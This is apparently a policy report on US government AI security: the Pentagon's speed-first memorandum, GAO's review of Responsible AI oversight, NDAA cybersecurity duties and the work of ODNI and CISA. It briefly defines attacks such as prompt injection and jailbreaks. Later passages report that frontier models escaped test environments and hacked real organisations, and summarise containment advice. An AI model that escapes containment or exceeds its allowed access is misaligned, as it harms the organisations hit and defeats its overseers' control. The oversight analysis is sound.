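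Hegseth argues for speed because he sees military AI as a race. He says commercial models improve so quickly that forces using one from several months ago are already behind. He also says the United States has two decades of combat data that no rival can match, but that the data is useless if developers and operators can't access it. He therefore argues that small teams should give operators AI, collect feedback within days and send out updates before an enemy can adapt. He says delay also leads to deaths and lost advantages, and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

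Several of the resulting orders affect how much checking a system gets:

- CDAO must arrange with vendors for the latest models to be ready for use within 30 days of public release. This is to be a "primary procurement criterion".
- The department must remove "blockers" in areas that include data sharing, authorizations to operate, and test and evaluation.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.
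- CDAO must bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum.

The order on blockers is ambiguous. It could mean removing whatever slows testing, such as two commands repeating the same test. Hegseth's call for "reciprocity", in which one part of the department accepts another's authorization, fits that reading. The order could also mean that testing itself is a blocker, which better fits the creation of a board that can waive requirements.

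The practical effect on the toolkits may be the same either way. The toolkits are voluntary, so the board has no need to waive them. But they matter mainly because reviewers want evidence, and many of the reviews are based on the department's own rules, which the board can waive. If a project can skip the review, its staff have less reason to do the paperwork.

The memorandum also discusses what "Responsible AI" means, under a heading that calls for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". Hegseth requires the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and to use models whose makers do not restrict lawful military uses. He gives CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity, and the department 180 days to start putting "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts.

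Neither demand is about whether a model can withstand an attack. Hegseth did not withdraw the older meaning of the term, and CDAO's website still presented the 2020 principles in September 2026. A conflict may arise when CDAO aligns its guidance, because the toolkits rest on principles that include minimising unintended bias, and the memorandum says diversity, equity and inclusion have no place in the department. CDAO could decide that the toolkits count as policy guidance and remove material from them, which would revise them without making AI more secure.

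The unclassified memorandum never mentions the toolkits, data poisoning or adversarial examples. Hegseth asks for measures of how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. He says future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact. He does not ask for measures of how well systems resist or detect attacks. Program managers usually try to improve the numbers their superiors collect, so this omission may matter more than the memorandum's rhetoric.

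### Whether 30 days is enough

The objection to Hegseth's timetable is that assurance takes time. Test results for one model are of little use in judging its successor, because new training data can introduce new weaknesses. Testers also need time to design attacks for each model.

The department's own experience is similar. In August 2026 it approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work "after months of security testing", Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* for Defense One. SABER allotted nine months to one stage of its exercises. Both comparisons are imperfect, because a first approval usually takes longer than an update to a product the department already knows, and SABER's staff are developing methods as well as applying them.

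Hegseth's supporters could reply that old models have weaknesses too, and that frequent replacement gives attackers less time to study each one. They could also say that much testing can be repeated from one model to the next. If CDAO kept a standing set of automated tests and vendors supplied models before release, 30 days might be enough for a new version of an office assistant.

It is much less likely to be enough for a system that helps identify targets, which testers need to try with real sensors, in bad weather and against opponents who change their methods. The memorandum sets one target for the latest models and does not allow more time for riskier uses. A slower schedule for those uses would answer most of the objection and sacrifice little of the speed Hegseth wants.

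Earlier leaders of the department also wanted speed, but they argued that assurance produced it because commanders adopt tools they trust. When the GenAI Toolkit came out, Radha Plumb, then head of CDAO, said that turning rules into a toolkit would help the department deploy new capabilities rapidly. The two administrations therefore disagree mostly about whether checks speed up or slow adoption. Neither has published figures that would settle this, such as how long projects took with and without the toolkit.

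### What congressional auditors found

GAO published its review on 14 October 2026. A Senate committee had asked it to examine how the department carries out and oversees its Responsible AI guidance. The review therefore covers Responsible AI as a whole, of which security is one part.

The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department between 12 June and 14 August 2025: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Each answered questions about one AI project. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks with some independence. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

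| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Project requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

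The answers on monitoring are the most relevant to the plan, which calls for critical systems to detect performance shifts and alert their operators. A project whose staff don't know whether anyone will monitor it is far from meeting that goal. Their uncertainty doesn't mean that anyone decided against monitoring, though, and some of the projects may have been at an early stage.

The headline of NPR's report, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), is a fair summary, but it can suggest that the projects broke rules. A project can lack a requirement matching the tenets without breaking any rule, particularly when the main tool for applying them is voluntary.

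The sample of ten cases is also small. CDAO officials counted 378 AI uses across the department in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. GAO warned that its sample can't show how common the problems are. The survey closed three weeks after the AI Action Plan came out and five months before Hegseth's strategy, so it shows roughly where the department started but can't show whether either document made things better or worse.

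Two survey comments help explain why a toolkit may not be enough. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the review, reports that a Marine Corps respondent said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. An Air Force respondent said companies' proprietary models did not reveal enough about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. A team that can't find out where a model's training data came from can do little to check the data for poisoning, however good its list of questions is.

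The review's evidence about CDAO itself is stronger, because it comes from the office's own officials and records. A 2023 memorandum gave the office ten Responsible AI posts, and by February 2026 it had filled three. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), published in Defense News, also reported that figure. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. In April 2026, nearly four years after the department adopted the pathway, CDAO's records showed that 29 of the pathway's 64 lines of effort were unfinished.

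The Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the department share problems and solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that they had difficulties during that period that collaboration would have eased. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out about other components' practices while it was building its own oversight.

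CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a generative AI toolkit. The office released that toolkit in December 2024, so it can explain only the start of the gap unless staff went on to prepare an unannounced update. Either way, the same few people seem to have been handling both the toolkit and the council's work. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter defining its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO thinks it could lapse again.

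GAO recommended that CDAO write a charter for the council and deal with the shortage of Responsible AI staff. The department agreed to both in an email. GAO lists both as open and gives no completion date. A charter is easy to write, but the staffing promise is harder to believe because CDAO's own officials called new hiring unlikely.

The department also has a poor record of following earlier advice. In December 2023, GAO recommended that CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partly agreed, and in August 2024 it said it would label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but needed more money to finish. As of September 2025, it had sent GAO nothing further. In the 2026 review, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on the AI workforce and collaboration.

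## What Congress, the intelligence agencies and Homeland Security have done

Congress has ordered the Defense Department to do some of what the White House only recommended. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 (FY2026 NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy, was enacted on 18 December 2025, five months after the AI Action Plan. Two of its sections deal directly with the security of AI systems. The department's new Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these duties because they are set by law.

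### The defense authorization act

The U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the secretary of defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to write and carry out a cybersecurity policy for all the department's AI. The policy must cover a system's whole life, set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and include training for staff. It must also protect against threats specific to AI. Congress names seven, including prompt injection, which the 2023 guidelines also cover. It did not define them, but the usual meanings of the other six are:

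- Model serialization attacks: hiding hostile code in the file that stores a model, so that it runs when somebody loads the file.
- Model tampering: altering a model, for example by changing its parameters.
- Data leakage: exposing sensitive information, as when a model repeats part of its training data.
- Model extraction: copying a model by collecting its answers to many questions.
- Jailbreaks: wording requests so that a model ignores its safety limits.
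- Supply chain attacks: corrupting software, data or models before they reach the department.

The list includes prompt injection, which the AI Action Plan never mentions, but omits data poisoning and adversarial examples, the two attacks that the plan gives as examples. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) places data poisoning under section 1512, although the term appears only in section 1513. The omission may not matter much, because Congress wrote "including" before the list and the policy's standards must protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", which could describe either attack.

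Section 1512 also requires the department to review its AI security practices and report to the Armed Services Committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps and assess the risks from AI software that staff use without authorization. It should therefore give Congress a broader picture than GAO's ten cases.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), Congress ordered a security framework for the Defense Department's AI suppliers. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering, theft, insider threats and continuous monitoring. The secretary must then write its requirements into the department's purchasing regulations or "take other similar action". The requirements will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under a defense contract, and will cover training data, source code and model parameters as well as the finished system.

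The framework must be stricter where theft or tampering would do more harm. For the most capable systems, Congress wants protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks. Where feasible, the department must build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its scheme for checking that contractors protect sensitive government information.

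The department can use CMMC instead of inventing a new inspection system, but CMMC's designers mainly wanted to stop thieves from breaking into contractors' networks. Poisoning may not involve a break-in, so to cover it the framework will need extra checks on where data came from and how the finished model behaves.

If a contractor supplies the language model that answers Air Force mechanics' questions, the voluntary toolkits prompt the unit to ask where the training data came from, but the contractor can refuse to answer. A contract clause could make the answer a condition of sale. An Air Force respondent told GAO that companies reveal too little about their models, and such a clause would help with that problem. Whether contracts will include one depends on how the department writes the framework.

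Congress set a deadline for a status update but not for the framework or the contract rules, and the secretary could meet it by reporting that work had barely started. The secretary must also weigh "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the security benefits. Most regulators weigh costs, but Hegseth has already said that moving too slowly is the greater risk, so he may well choose light requirements.

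| Document | Section | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cybersecurity policy | 1512 | 16 June 2026 | Defense Department |
| Report on current practices | 1512 | 31 August 2026 | Armed Services Committees |
| Status update | 1513 | 16 June 2026 | Congressional defense committees |
| Security framework | 1513 | None | Defense Department and its contractors |

All three deadlines have passed, but there is no confirmation that the department met them. Neither section requires it to publish the documents, so their absence from the public record doesn't mean it missed the deadlines. Contract rules would be easier to track, because the department normally publishes changes to its purchasing regulations.

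According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1533 of the act creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles. This could turn some of the toolkits' voluntary questions into a standard process. Section 1507 stops the secretary from eliminating certain red teams without a certification to Congress. But section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud-hosted systems, and short timelines could leave less time for testing.

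### The intelligence community's assurance standard

The intelligence agencies already have a binding rule similar to part of the plan. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), usually called Directive 505, requires them to test their AI for "unexpected performance shifts". Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, signed it three days before President Trump took office. The Trump administration made technical amendments to reflect the president's orders against diversity programmes but left the directive in force.

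Under the directive, agencies must also enter each model in a shared register, track its origins and audit it periodically. Staff may use malicious techniques against their own agency's AI only with prior approval, for purposes such as testing. But agencies can decide how often to test for performance shifts, and can waive minimum risk-management practices if they report the waiver within three days.

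The White House asked ODNI to publish a standard on AI assurance under this directive. The standard could answer questions the directive leaves open, including how large a shift should worry an agency and what evidence shows that a model can resist attack.

ODNI does not appear to have published the AI assurance standard that the plan calls for. In July 2026, its list of policies showed no standard under Directive 505, although it did show one under a directive on sourcing. The list is limited evidence because it carried a notice that policies were under review, and ODNI may have issued a standard without making it public. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that the office was developing a policy framework and standards. Their stated purpose was faster adoption, and the article did not mention assurance. Work on the plan's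 standard may be under way, but these sources do not confirm it.

Congress has added two related tasks. Section 6603 of the defense act calls for standards for testing common uses of AI on nine qualities, which range from performance to trustworthiness but do not include security. Section 6601 fits the plan better because it directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states.

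### Sharing information about attacks

Work on the AI-ISAC, the plan's proposed centre for sharing threat information, was unfinished at the last public update, on 3 February 2026. Nick Andersen, then head of cybersecurity at CISA, said that agencies were circulating a draft memorandum on setting it up and that there was no timeline. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, officials were still considering several options. Andersen said they wanted to get the centre right so that industry would not feel the need to build a parallel one. No launch seems to have been announced since.

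Each existing centre of this kind serves one sector, such as banking or electricity. The AI-ISAC would be the first to cover a technology. If somebody poisoned a data set that a water utility, a hospital and a bank had all used, each might see only a few odd results. A centre that received reports from all three could connect those results.

Since then, the administration has put much of its effort into a different problem, AI that finds weaknesses in ordinary software. President Trump issued an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the order gave the Treasury the lead on a new AI cyber clearinghouse and Homeland Security only a consulting role. In July the White House set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about these weaknesses,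 according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

The July group could make the AI-ISAC easier to build, since many of the same companies would belong to both. But it is not a substitute, because its announced purpose is to fix flaws that AI discovers. The AI-ISAC is also supposed to spread warnings about threats to AI security, such as a poisoned training set, which may contain no software flaw for the group to fix.

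Either body depends on companies being willing to share information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set up the voluntary process for companies and the government to exchange threat information. The Congressional Research Service reported in April that the act had expired on 30 January 2026. But Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, wrote in November that it would expire in December, which implies that Congress had revived it in between. This uncertainty about the law's future makes it hard for companies to plan long-term sharing arrangements.

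### Guidance, playbooks and a smaller CISA

Homeland Security has published advice on AI security, mostly through CISA, but none of it is clearly the guidance the plan requested on responding to AI-specific vulnerabilities. In May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with allied agencies on adopting agentic AI. Buyers can use this guidance and the December 2025 principles for industrial equipment.

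A more detailed document came out in October, after a summer in which several companies' models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. CISA wrote it with the National Security Agency and CAISI (now CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its name), according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The agencies advise AI developers to restrict what a model can reach during tests, watch for agents leaving notes for one another, and decide in advance when to shut a test down. They warn against relying only on other AI systems for monitoring.

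This advice is practical for containing a capable model, but it is less useful to a utility that suspects someone has poisoned its fault detector. The utility needs to know how to confirm the attack, which data to discard and when it is safe to restore an older version.

The White House wanted CISA to revise its incident and vulnerability playbooks so that responders consult an agency's chief AI officer during an incident. No revision has been confirmed. CISA did release an AI playbook, which CISA (2025) described as a voluntary process for sharing information, but that was in January 2025, six months before the plan.

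Consulting the chief AI officer makes sense because responders may not know which systems use a suspect model. CISA had not replaced its own chief AI officer by May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025. President Trump's budget proposal would cut up to $707 million more and as many as 766 jobs, although CISA planned to hire over 300 people for critical roles.

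These losses probably matter more for AI than for routine work, because experts in AI security were among those who left. Andersen, by then acting director, insisted in June that CISA was ready. He told a conference that CISA's name was "all over" the June order and that the agency would help the Treasury build its clearinghouse, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The many duties the order gives CISA show that the White House still expects work from it, but not that it has enough people to do that work.

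In October, the president announced the "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had taken over the White House's AI work. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that CISA, whose job is to help infrastructure operators, was missing from public discussion of the task force a month later. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with operators without CISA. CISA staff may be taking part out of public view.

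An unnamed source had told Axios in May that Trump associates CISA with its former director's statements that the 2020 election was secure. That is one person's account of an earlier period, not an official reason for leaving CISA out of the task force. The agency's prospects depend partly on Michael LoSapio, a Palantir executive whom Trump has nominated as director. In November, *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026) reported that LoSapio avoided questions on those subjects at a confirmation hearing.

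### Whether voluntary measures are enough

Nearly everything Homeland Security has offered to private companies is voluntary. Before the plan existed, supporters of CISA's voluntary secure-by-design campaign credited it with getting industry to agree on shared security principles, while critics compared the result to a "pinky promise" made in place of regulation, CyberScoop reported.

The state of the science gives supporters a good argument. A regulator cannot easily require a model to resist poisoning when no test reliably shows that it does. A premature rule might make companies complete paperwork for weak tests, and amending it could take years. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which is mainly about AI in attack and defense, found no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in either role.

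Fear of punishment can also keep companies from disclosing attacks. In November, the White House task force discussed how to get infrastructure operators to describe AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade association, objects to regulation more broadly. He told CyberScoop that controlling the industry was a "failed model" and blamed it for the European Union's lack of a serious technology sector.

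The critics' best argument is that companies have too little incentive to make their products secure. Security takes time and money, while customers suffer much of the harm when it fails. A company that delays a product for more testing may also lose sales to a competitor that does not. A rule that applies to both would remove that disadvantage.

The escapes of summer 2026 give the critics some support. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all contributed to the 2023 guidelines, which advise developers to monitor how their systems behave. All three later said that their models had broken out of test environments, and experts told Johnson that these environments had lacked outside monitoring and adequate technical controls. Endorsing good practice was clearly not enough to ensure that the companies followed it. But the guidelines were not written to address escaping agents, and nobody knows how many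 escapes a binding rule would have stopped.

Uncertainty about tests is a reason not to mandate a particular score, but it is a weaker objection to duties that a company can clearly meet or fail, such as keeping records of training data, reporting attacks and giving outside testers access. The government can already impose some of these duties on parts of the market. Section 1513 lets the Defense Department impose them through contracts, and CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies. In June, Andersen promised directives on managing software vulnerabilities. CISA could use the same power to make agencies monitor their own AI.

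Neither power covers a town's water utility or the company that sells it a fault detector. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to declare AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Johnson (2026) reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the designation would give the industry access to free federal help, including incident response and threat intelligence. It would mainly expand assistance, so it would not settle the argument over enforcement. A former Homeland Security official predicted a fight between departments over which should lead.

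Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, in October 2026 to ask for a stronger federal role in AI standards and testing. They want CAISI to lead work on "technically grounded and measurable standards", according to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. They also want CAISI, the national laboratories and the Energy Department to test models, and want testing opened to universities and other qualified outsiders. AI companies and evaluators they choose now do most of the testing, and nondisclosure agreements limit what those evaluators can publish.

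Measurable standards would provide a way to tell whether a developer has done enough, which both the plan and the 2023 guidelines lack. The senators, however, are mainly concerned about what advanced models might do to other people's systems. Tests for dangerous abilities might not reveal a backdoor in a simple model that runs a pump.

The letter has no legal force, and the administration's existing arrangement with AI companies is voluntary and largely secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House had declined to hand over key documents about the arrangement, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Members of Congress have proposed bills to regulate frontier AI (the most capable models), but none has become law.
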